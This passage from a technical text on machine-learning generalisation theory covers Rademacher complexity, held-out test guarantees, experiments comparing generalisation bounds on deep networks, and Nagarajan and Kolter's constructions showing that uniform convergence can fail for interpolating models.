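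An infinite list works too, provided that the shares of δ add up to at most δ. Sutherland (2023), in *Margins and SVMs*, uses the limits 2r, 4r, 8r and so on, where r is a starting value fixed in advance, and gives the kth limit a share of 6δ/(π²k²). With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector of length at least r then satisfies

test error ≤ training ramp loss + (1/√n) [ 4C‖w‖ + √( ln log₂(2‖w‖/r) ) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2 ) ],

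where C limits the length of the inputs and γ is 1. The double logarithm arises because a vector of length ‖w‖ needs only about log₂(‖w‖/r) doublings, and the concentration term depends on the logarithm of that number. For ‖w‖ = 10 and r = 1, this part adds 0.005.

Doubling the limit loosens the bound much more than adding classes does. A weight vector just over one limit has to use the next, which is twice as large, so the formula has 4C‖w‖ where a class fixed in advance would have 2C‖w‖. In the example, the total added to the training loss is 0.19, compared with 0.098 for the list of 100 limits. Raising the limit by 1% at a time instead of doubling it brings the total down to 0.102, because the extra classes add less to the bound than the finer rounding removes. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*,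 proved a bound of this kind for margins chosen after seeing the data. They halve the margin at each step but remark that any factor above 1 would work in place of 2.

Leaving out the starting value r causes errors. Worrell's final formula takes the square root of a quantity proportional to log₂‖w‖, which is negative for any weight vector with norm below 1. Sutherland says that a theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* has no such r because the theorem is wrong.

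A list like this can also guide training. Structural risk minimisation trains a model in each class and keeps the one with the smallest bound. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, shows that not knowing the best class k in advance adds a term of order M √( ln k / n ), which is negligible when n is much larger than ln k. The method's weakness is that its results depend on how good the bound is. If the complexity term is ten times too large, the method favours models that are too simple. Sutherland describes trying several classes and choosing with a separate validation set as the practical solution.

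When the loss range depends on the class, each entry on the list needs its own M. For the logistic loss, M = BC, so the concentration term for the entry with B = 10 is 0.087 instead of 0.0087.

For a deep network with a norm for each layer, each entry in the list has to be a combination of limits, one per layer. With 20 layers and 100 possible limits for each, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations, but the concentration term rises only to 0.031. Rounding is again the larger problem, because rounding each norm up by 5% multiplies the product of the 20 norms by 2.7. For bounds that depend only on the product, such as that of Golowich and colleagues, a single list of limits on the product avoids this compounding.

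### Estimating the complexity with random signs

Instead of using a formula for the complexity, the engineer can try to estimate it by fitting random signs. Bartlett and Mendelson show in their Theorem 11 that a single pattern of signs is enough for a good estimate. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) objects that this method requires 2ⁿ training runs, one for each pattern, but that many are needed only to compute the empirical complexity exactly. For 50,000 examples, 2ⁿ has more than 15,000 digits.

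They state the result for functions between −1 and 1, but it extends easily to a loss with range M. Subtract the midpoint of the interval from every loss, so that all values lie between −M/2 and M/2. Draw the signs once, and let T be the largest score, (1/n) Σ sᵢ g(zᵢ), that any function in the class achieves. Averaged over samples and signs, T equals R_n(G). Now replace one example together with its sign. The term sᵢ g(zᵢ) stays between −M/2 and M/2, so T changes by at most M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, applied in both directions, gives

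P( |T − R_n(G)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² / M² ).

With 50,000 examples and M = 1, T is within 0.006 of R_n(G) with probability 95%. For functions between −1 and 1, M = 2 and Bartlett and Mendelson's complexity is twice the one here, so the right-hand side becomes their 2 exp(−ε²n/8). Without the shift, the losses would lie between 0 and M, a term could move from −M to M, and the margin of error would double.

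We can also put T straight into the bound. Replacing one example and its sign changes the worst gap by at most M/n and 2T by at most 2M/n, so the argument for the empirical complexity carries over. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2T + 3M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This has the same last term as the bound with the full average over signs, so using one draw costs nothing in the guarantee.

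For binary classification error, the complexity term 2T equals 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error rate of any model in the class on one set of labels assigned by fair coin tosses.

*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives an intuitive reason for this. Random labels are the worst case for learning, because any classifier has a test error of 1/2 on them. If the gap on real labels is no larger than the gap on random ones, it is at most 1/2 − e. This is half the complexity term, and the work notes that the heuristic does not give the exact bound. The factor of 2 is still needed, as the class of memorising functions showed earlier.

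The method is unsafe for neural networks because T must be the true maximum over the class, and the optimiser may not find it. Suppose a network can fit any labels, so the true complexity term is 1. If the optimiser stalls at an error rate of 40% on the coin tosses, the engineer will compute a complexity term of 0.2 and issue a false guarantee. Even for linear classifiers, as Sutherland points out, finding the lowest error rate is NP-hard when no classifier is perfect, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

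An imperfect optimiser can only underestimate T. If a network fits the coin tosses perfectly, as deep networks often can, the bound for its class is vacuous, but the bound may also be vacuous when the trained network fails to fit them. Restricting the class to models that the optimiser can reach doesn't solve this problem, because the class would have to include what the optimiser returns for every possible labelling, and a model trained on other labels might match these signs better than the model trained on them.

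For linear scores, the maximum is exactly B times the length of the vector (1/n) Σ sᵢxᵢ. But the scores in the worked example lie between −10 and 10, a range of 20, so the estimate has a margin of error of 0.11 at δ = 0.05, even in one direction. The formula based on the lengths of the inputs bounds the complexity of the scores by 0.045, so it is much more useful here than the estimate.

### Comparison with a held-out test

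An engineer who can hold out 10,000 labelled examples from training can bound the test error more simply. The trained classifier does not depend on these examples, so it counts as a model fixed in advance. For M = 1 and δ = 0.05, its test error is at most the held-out error plus 0.012, with no complexity term. If the held-out error is 2%, this limit is 3.2%, and an exact binomial calculation lowers it to about 2.25%.

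In the worked example, the class-wide bound adds 0.098 to the training ramp loss. A held-out test with only 156 examples adds the same amount, but to an error rate instead of the larger ramp loss. The class-wide bound is therefore a poor substitute for even a small test set when certifying one trained classifier.

The class-wide bound leaves all 50,000 examples available for training, and it covers every model in the class, including any that the engineer trains later on the same data. A held-out certificate covers only the model that was tested, not one retrained later on all the data. Unlike a held-out error of 2%, the class-wide bound also offers a possible reason why the classifier works, since it ties low test error to a small ratio of norm to margin. That reason may be wrong, and a bound of 14.8% for a classifier with a true error of 2% leaves most of its success unexplained.

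Worrell describes another guarantee that needs no test set. It covers support vector machines, whose solution depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors. Removing any other example leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier would have labelled that example correctly even without training on it. The expected test error is therefore at most the expected share of support vectors in a sample with one more example. If that share is 6%, the average test error is at most 6%. The bound applies to the average over possible samples, not to the particular classifier that the engineer has trained.

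A large loss range also affects a held-out test, but the test involves a single fixed model, so the engineer can use the empirical Bernstein bound, as in the earlier truck example.

### When the assumptions fail

Both guarantees assume independent examples from the distribution that the classifier will face. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, calls this assumption overwhelmingly usual but "definitely not always true".

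Suppose the 50,000 examples are frames from 500 independent videos, with 100 frames each. Replacing one video can change the worst gap by M/500, so the concentration term must use n = 500. The complexity term must also use n = 500, because only examples from different videos are independent. The first frames of all the videos form an independent sample of size 500, as do the second frames, and so on. The complexity term rises from 0.089 to 0.89 and the concentration term from 0.0087 to 0.087. With a training ramp loss of 0.05, the bound rises from 0.148 to 1.03, which is vacuous.

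The held-out bound is also looser, though less so. If the 10,000 held-out frames come from 100 videos, its term is 0.12 instead of 0.012. This assumes the engineer kept every frame of those videos out of the training set. A random split of the frames would put frames from the same video in both sets, so the held-out error would measure how well the classifier recognises videos it has already seen.

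A change in the distribution can raise the average loss however large the sample is. If 3% of future examples come from a source that the sample never included, the increase can be as much as 0.03M. For an error rate, that is three percentage points. For the trucks, it is 1.5 per truck, which is more than the cost of checking every truck.

Sutherland gives an example of two models that are indistinguishable until the distribution changes. Suppose the data list each person's height twice, in metres and in inches. A linear model that puts a weight of 1 on the metres column makes the same predictions as one that puts a weight of 0.0254 on the inches column, so no test on such data could separate them. If a later dataset leaves the inches column blank, the first model still works, but the second predicts zero for everyone.

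A held-out test also loses its guarantee when the engineer uses the results to design the next model. If 100 models are fixed in advance, the same test set can be used to score all of them, and the term for 10,000 examples rises only from 0.012 to 0.019. But suppose the labels are coin tosses, and the engineer scores 401 random classifiers, reverses the predictions of those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels about 50.4% of the time on average, and the vote agrees about 56% of the time, although it will be right on only 50% of new examples. This gap of 6 points is almost three times the term for 402 models fixed in advance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the guarantee for such adaptive use is exponentially worse in the number of queries, and suggests that it becomes vacuous once there are as many queries as test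 examples.

Cross-validation and the bootstrap, which reuse the data, do not help. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) reports an experiment in which an analyst used a held-out set to check which variables were correlated with the label, then used it again to test the classifier built from those variables. The held-out score was misleading, but a mechanism called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns from each query, avoided the problem. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), methods that add noise to the answers can support quadratically more queries than an ordinary test set in the worst case.

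Reusing test sets has caused less overfitting on well-known benchmarks than this theory suggests. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* recounts that accuracy generally fell on the new sets, but newer models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. Overfitting through reuse would have hurt the newer models most, so a slight change in the distribution is a more likely cause of the drop. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study of Kaggle's classification competitions that also found no significant overfitting of this kind. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers one possible explanation, which is that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit. For a series of tests, *Dive into Deep Learning*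 (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use.

The class-wide bound still holds if the engineer retrains a hundred times on the same 50,000 examples and studies the mistakes each time, as long as every model belongs to a class on the original list. A held-out test does not allow this kind of reuse. The bound fails if the engineer adds new input features because of those mistakes, or if the linear classifier uses features that a network learned from the same examples, because the original list then no longer covers every model the engineer was willing to consider.

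## Checking the bound against experiments on deep networks

A generalisation bound can be valid for a deep network without explaining why the network does well on new data, for instance because the bound is vacuous. An explanatory bound should be below the trivial value and change as the test error does. It should fall with more training data, rise with wrong training labels, and rank networks and datasets in the same order as their test errors. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give a similar list and add that the bound should apply to the trained network without modification. They knew of no bound that met every requirement.

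The experiments below test these requirements for error rates. The bounds they examine use the 0-1 or ramp loss, so M is 1 throughout. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the concentration term is only 0.0055, so the range constant does not cause the failures that follow.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on images with random labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in 10 classes, a small version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights, trained without regularisation, fitted every random label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When trained the same way on the true labels, the network again fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

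ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When these photographs were given random labels, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of the labels without any retuning of the training settings. With dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to discourage overfitting, it still fitted 91.2%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit arbitrary labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The network projects the inputs onto a line so that they become n different numbers, and each number has a hidden unit that switches on just below it. Only the first unit is active at the smallest number, so its output weight can be set to produce that number's label. The second unit can then correct the output at the next number without changing the output at the smallest, and so on along the line. For the CIFAR-10 images,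 cropped to 2,352 values each, this takes about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

Suppose each training image gets a random sign, and the images with plus signs get wrong labels while the others keep their true ones. A network that fits these new labels has a loss, measured against the true labels, of 1 on the images with plus signs and 0 on the rest. The average of sign times loss is then about 1/2, the maximum Rademacher complexity for 0-1 loss.

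Drawing new labels at random for five ninths of the images produces such a pattern, with about half of all labels wrong, because one random label in ten is correct by chance. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of random labels from none to all, and the networks fitted every mixture tested. As the previous section showed, a single draw of signs is usually enough for a good estimate, so the complexity term for the whole class is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. For ImageNet, if half-wrong labels are no harder to fit than random ones, the 95.2% fit to random labels implies a term of 0.90 or more.

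The bound also doesn't change with label noise. As the share of random labels rose, the test error climbed steadily towards 90% while the training error stayed at zero. A bound computed only from the architecture, the images and the training error has the same value throughout. To be valid for random labels, that value must be at least about 90%, so it can't explain a test error of 14% on the true labels.

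The problem in this test is the choice of class. The complexity term is accurate because the set of all networks with this architecture can produce almost any pattern of errors, and a better proof would not change that. But a smaller class around the networks that training finds on real data might still have low complexity. Zhang and colleagues allow for this possibility, saying their reasoning applies "unless we further restrict the network".

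"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" questions whether a limit on the norm is the right restriction. The paper fits a kernel model exactly to the MNIST training labels, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the norm rose from 220 to 390. This shows that the norm alone is a poor guide to test error, but it is weaker evidence against norm bounds than it looks, because they multiply the norm by the length of the inputs, and preprocessing changes the inputs.

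Some evidence suggests that training can use a smaller class without losing accuracy. With weight decay, a small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, yet its test accuracy on true labels was slightly higher than without weight decay. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) studies self-adaptive training, which corrects suspicious labels using the network's own predictions. It also failed to fit random labels, and its measured complexity seemed to approach zero as the training set grew. But the optimiser may have missed a better fit, so neither result proves that the class is simple. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) accepts the same limitation when it uses accuracy on random labels to estimate Rademacher complexity.

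### More data, larger bounds

Limiting the weight norms is the obvious way to define a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether the resulting bounds fall as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updating the weights after every example. They stopped training once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which let them set γ = 10 in every bound and keep the training term at or below 0.01.

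The test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related bound by Neyshabur and three co-authors both grew roughly as n^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the test error to about 30% of its former value and make the bounds about 6.6 times larger.

Both bounds divide by √n, so their numerators must have grown like n^1.18. Most of this growth came from the product of the spectral norms, which was roughly proportional to n. The distance of the weights from their starting values also grew, at least as fast as n^0.4. For the bounds to fall as fast as the test error, their numerators could have grown no faster than n^0.07.

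When Nagarajan and Kolter instead set γ to the median training margin, which grew like n^0.2, the bounds still grew like n^0.48. That choice also counts half the training examples as errors, which adds 0.5 to the bound before the complexity term. The norms also grew when they trained with squared error, so the growth isn't specific to cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger scores.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, the number of examples per update. With batches of 32, the bounds fell like n^−0.23, though the test error fell faster, like n^−0.44. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, larger batches reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly. Depth also mattered, since for a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units the norm-dependent parts of the bounds were almost flat, falling at best like n^−0.066. The bounds therefore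 grow with n only in some training settings, but they did not track the test error in any of the settings above.

Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments suggest that centring the class somewhere other than the initial weights would not stop it from growing with the sample size n. They trained two networks from the same starting point on independent samples, and the distance between the final weights grew with n much as the distance from initialisation did. Any ball that contains both networks must have a radius of at least half that distance. Yet every network on the straight line between them had about the same test error. Much of the distance in the bounds therefore makes little difference to accuracy.

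The complexity term is at fault here, because norms that grow this fast define a class far richer than the test error suggests. The lower bounds described earlier show that the complexity of the scores grows with the product of the norms, so a sharper proof could reduce the constants but not remove this growth. The step from scores to losses could also loosen the bound. If a network's scores had tall bumps around its training examples, the norms could be large while the decision boundary stayed simple. Nagarajan and Kolter looked for this effect and found too little of it to explain the failure. They suspect the proof technique itself, and construct models for which uniform convergence provably fails, which the next section describes.

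Parameter-counting bounds pass this test because they always shrink like 1/√n. But for these networks, depth times width divided by √60,000 is about 21 before constants, so the bounds fail the requirement to be below 1.

### Ranking trained networks

A bound far above 1 could still be informative if it ranked networks correctly, because a constant factor doesn't change an ordering. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Including repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures. They stopped training each network at the same cross-entropy,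 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted much of the ranking.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the generalisation gap put in the same order, minus the share put in opposite orders. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0 and a reversed ranking scores −1. A measure can score well by tracking one influential setting, so they also compared networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results. For example, a measure that recorded only depth would score 0.362 on the first test but 0.11 on the second.

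| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed, averaged | Only depth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
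| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

The spectral bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks in this study tended to have smaller gaps, but every extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. More dropout also usually reduced the gap while increasing the norms. A valid upper limit can be high for a network whose test error is low, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they do mean that the limit can't be the reason one network generalises better than another.

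Sharpness did best. It is high if a small change to the weights in the worst direction raises the training error to 10%. The version in the table measures each change relative to the size of the weight. PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover networks with randomly perturbed weights, use a related idea and also ranked fairly well. Jiang and colleagues caution that they studied only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets. They also left out data augmentation, because many networks trained with it could not fit their data closely enough.

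Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object that averages hide failures. They took pairs of experimental settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 or 3, trained ten networks for each setting, and recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was within the noise. In about 1.6 million ranking evaluations, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time on at least one comparison.

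That is a severe standard, since one bad case among many is enough to fail it. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms increased with n instead, mostly for shallow, narrow networks, which agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding.
- For changes in depth, many measures failed in most comparisons, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better.
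- Width had so little effect on test error that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons survived the noise filter, and every measure failed badly on at least one of those.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

Path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well on average in both studies, while spectral measures did poorly. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied similar tests to medical images and found that flatness- and path-based measures were the most robust and Frobenius-norm measures the least.

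These comparisons again suggest that the problem is the complexity term. Many of the measures are bounds with their constants removed, so loose constants can't explain why they rank networks in the wrong order. M can't explain it either, because the concentration term, where M appears, is the same for all networks trained on the same number of examples.

Dziugaite and colleagues also warn against expecting too much of any measure. Rescaling a linear classifier's weights after training changes a bound based on the weights' norm but leaves every prediction the same. The norm may still be a useful guide to generalisation among classifiers trained in the same way, because the data and the training method together determine it.

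### Small changes to the training method

The path norm, one of the better performers in these rankings, depends strongly on training details that barely affect test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Their version of the path norm uses squared weights instead of absolute values, then divides the square root of the sum by √n.

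With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell fairly steadily as n grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 10⁻¹ and had no consistent trend. With Adam's learning rate reduced to 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude as n grew. The test error barely differed between the three settings.

The clearest reversal came when they added label noise to a two-class version of the data. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels rose. At a rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with the noise. With Adam, the trend also reversed between learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. Someone who saw only one of these settings could conclude that noisier data lead to simpler networks.

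To compare measures, Zhang and Louis looked at pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. In a typical pair, the path norms differed by a factor of about 2.9. The products of spectral norms for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 differed by a factor of about 10²³, which can result from a factor of only 3 per layer. The number of weights was the same in both runs, but it ranked networks badly in the earlier comparison, so stability is only a minimum requirement for a measure.

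Part of the problem is that many sets of weights compute the same function. Normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, can cancel any overall change in the size of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that when this holds for all the trained weights, training with an exponentially growing learning rate can produce exactly the same function at every step as training with a fixed one, while the weights grow ever larger. In their experiment, path norms and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. Folding batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights before measuring them, as Jiang and colleagues did, should remove this effect, because the enlarged weights are then divided by an equally enlarged scale.

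Zhang and Louis suggest that the rest comes from implicit bias, the tendency of an optimiser to prefer some solutions among the many that fit the data. They offer an analogy with linear regression. Suppose training picks the solution with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ |wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p is between 1 and 2. As n grows, the ℓ_r norm of that solution keeps changing in one direction if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it. With r = 1.5, for example, it levels off for p = 1.5 but not for p = 2. Changing the optimiser may similarly change the effective p of a deep network, but Zhang and Louis have not shown that this happens in ResNet-50.

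The fault in this test is that the complexity term depends on the weights when test error depends only on the function they compute. Zhang and Louis therefore favour a PAC-Bayes bound that refers to functions. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and 1 − η over a random choice among the functions that fit it, the test error satisfies

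−ln(1 − test error) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η) ] / (n − 1).

With 10,000 examples, δ = η = 0.05 and P = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the test error would be below 9.7%. Noisy labels are harder for a random network to fit, so they lower P and raise the bound. In the experiments, the bound increased smoothly with label noise and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty. A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights gave nearly the same value for each dataset.

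The bound also has limits, most of which Zhang and Louis acknowledge. It covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, rather than the particular one that training finds. They estimate P with a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide networks, which leaves out how finite networks learn useful features from data. The estimate ignores the optimiser and the learning rate, so the bound doesn't change with them and can't explain why one training method gives a lower test error than another.

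## Whether uniform convergence can explain models that fit their training data perfectly

Norm-based bounds fail for the networks in the previous section. Using a smaller class, based on a more exact description of the networks that training finds, does not always give a useful bound either. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems in which no such class does, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution and the training algorithm. The models in these problems interpolate, meaning they fit their training data perfectly, and make almost no mistakes on new data.

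### The smallest class that could work

A uniform convergence bound covers the trained model with probability 1 − δ only if the class contains the model that training returns on all but a fraction δ of samples. So choose a collection C of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let H_C contain only the models that the algorithm returns on samples in C. (Random choices such as the initial weights stay fixed.) The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is then

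ε_unif = the smallest value, over all choices of C, of the largest |L(h) − L_S(h)| for S in C and h in H_C.

Here S and h vary separately, so the definition covers each model's error on every sample in C, including those it wasn't trained on. We may ignore a fraction δ of samples, but the bound fails because we must ignore the same ones for every model.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

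In the main example, the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. Each input has a few informative coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step to increase y f(x) on every training example. Its weight vector is then Σ yᵢxᵢ.

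The margin of an example has three parts. Each of the n training examples contributes 4/n through its informative coordinates, for a total of 4. If the example was in the training set, its own noise contributes its squared length, about 32. The noise in the other training examples contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is 1 if D = 1,024n.

| Example | Informative part | Its own noise | Noise of other examples | Margin |
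|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | 32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | none | about ±1 | about 4 |
| In the training set, noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

The classifier fits its training set and mislabels only about 0.003% of new examples, those for which the random part falls below −4. But if we reverse the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set, leaving the labels and informative coordinates unchanged, the classifier mislabels every example in the altered set.

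The reversed sample S′ is exactly as probable as S, because the noise is symmetric around zero. This is the key to the proof. Take any collection C and draw S at random. Four things could go wrong:

- S is not in C.
- S′ is not in C.
- The model trained on S has a test error above ε.
- That model labels some example in S′ correctly.

The first three each have probability at most δ, where ε is the test error that the algorithm exceeds with probability at most δ. The fourth has probability at most 2δ/3 if D is large enough. The total is less than 4δ, so for δ ≤ 1/4 there is some sample S for which none of them happens. The model trained on this S belongs to H_C and has a test error of at most ε, but its error on S′, which is in C, is 1. Therefore

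ε_unif ≥ 1 − ε.

The theorem requires D to exceed a constant times both n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε). It covers the ramp loss as well as the 0-1 loss.

The norm bound for linear classifiers fails here. The weight vector has length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so with γ = 36 the complexity term is about 1.9 at every sample size. The theorem also shows that knowing more about the weights would not help. Even if we fixed the informative weights at their exact values and used the known distribution of the noise weights, the bound would still be nearly vacuous.

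The Rademacher bound limits only how far test loss exceeds training loss, but a theorem about gaps in both directions still applies to it because its complexity term covers both. Reversing all the random signs leaves R_n(G) unchanged, so symmetrisation also shows that the largest value of L_S(h) − L(h) is on average at most 2R_n(G). For most samples S, the class H_C contains the model trained on S′, which misclassifies every example in S. With δ = 0.05, the complexity term is therefore at least about 0.87 for every choice of C. Reducing M, which is already 1, could not help because the failure is in the complexity term.

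### Two spheres and a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained by ordinary means. The inputs were drawn uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 for the first class and one of radius 1.1 for the second. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell the classes apart, using training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They ran SGD until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

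The test error fell roughly as n^−0.5. To build the counterpart of S′, they moved each training point straight onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new points are again uniform on the two spheres, so this dataset is as probable as the original, yet the network misclassified all of it. Their plots show that this happens because the decision boundary bends around each training point far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. The distorted regions cover so little of either sphere that new examples rarely fall in them.

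The argument failed when the outer sphere had radius 2, because the network made no errors on either the test set or the constructed one. The argument also weakens if n is too large relative to the network's width or the number of input dimensions. The results do not rule out that uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple boundary with many microscopic fluctuations, but the sphere experiment shows only that standard training can produce such a boundary. Nobody has an equivalent of S′ for photographs, where we don't know which changes leave the distribution the same.

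### Whether the bound needs both directions

In the linear example, the model that breaks the bound has a high error on the sample and a low test error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) point out in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that a gap in this direction is harmless. An engineer only needs an upper bound on L(h) − L_S(h), the test error minus the sample error.

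No theorem of this kind can rule out a one-sided uniform bound on L(h) − L_S(h), the test error minus the training error. If an algorithm returns, on nearly every training sample, a model with test error at most ε, we can take the class of all models with test error at most ε. Then L(h) − L_S(h) is at most ε for every model in the class, because training error is never negative. This bound is tight but circular, since we have to know the test errors to define the class.

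The theorem therefore limits methods of proof. Bounds based on covering numbers, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity all control the gap between training and test error in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no simple way to make them one-sided. They extend the result to the main ways of converting PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for a single network.

### Bounding a simpler model nearby

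Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided uniform convergence but apply it to a surrogate, a simpler model related to the trained one. For a trained model h and a surrogate q,

L(h) − L_S(h) = [L(h) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L_S(q)] + [L_S(q) − L_S(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. The surrogate belongs to a much smaller class, but it may fit the training data less well, which increases the last bracket.

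In the linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a surrogate. The remaining weights are 2nu whatever the sample, so the surrogate class has one member and zero complexity. The difficulty is now in the first bracket, where we must show that the noise weights rarely change a prediction on new data. The calculation with margins of 4 ± 1 shows this, but it isn't a uniform convergence argument. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same surrogate and objected that its bound would not fully explain the original classifier. Both sides are right, because Negrea and colleagues use uniform convergence for only part of the explanation.

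Their main application is linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them. Its surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. No model can have an expected squared error below the noise variance σ². The surrogate's training loss on the noisy labels and its test loss are both about σ², so the middle bracket is small. A separate analysis of random matrices, by Bartlett, Long and two co-authors, bounds the first bracket. Negrea and colleagues originally claimed the result under weaker conditions on the inputs, but adopted the conditions of that earlier analysis after Alexander Tsigler found a missing hypothesis.

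They also propose a general method, which is to forget part of the training data and average the model over what that part might have been. The averaged model has the same expected test loss as the original, so the first bracket is zero on average. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 random bits and a learner labels every string correctly, except for the exact opposites of its 1,000 training strings. Uniform convergence fails for this learner because the opposite of a random sample is as likely to be drawn as the sample itself. Redrawing the first 20 bits of each training string at random and averaging the resulting classifiers gives a loss of at most 1,000/2²⁰ on any string. The loss range M therefore falls from 1 to about 0.001, and their theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap by 1.4%. The example only illustrates the method, because simple counting already shows that the original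 learner's test error is at most 1,000/2¹⁰⁰. Nobody has shown which information to forget to get a comparable bound for a deep network.

### Considering only models with zero training loss

Zhou and colleagues instead require the bound to hold only for models in the class that fit the observed sample exactly. The class is still fixed in advance, and the theorem has the form "for every h in H, if L_S(h) = 0 then L(h) is at most this much". Vapnik and Valiant used such statements in the 1980s for data without noise. The restriction excludes the models that caused trouble above, because they get the sample wrong.

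Their test case is regression with a few useful features and a very large number of junk features, whose tiny variances add up to λ. With enough junk features, the vectors of their values for any two examples are almost perpendicular, so the weights on these features can store the label noise of each training example separately. A new example has different values for these features, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction. The minimum-norm interpolator then predicts like ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) using only the useful features. If λ/n goes to zero as n grows, its test loss approaches σ².

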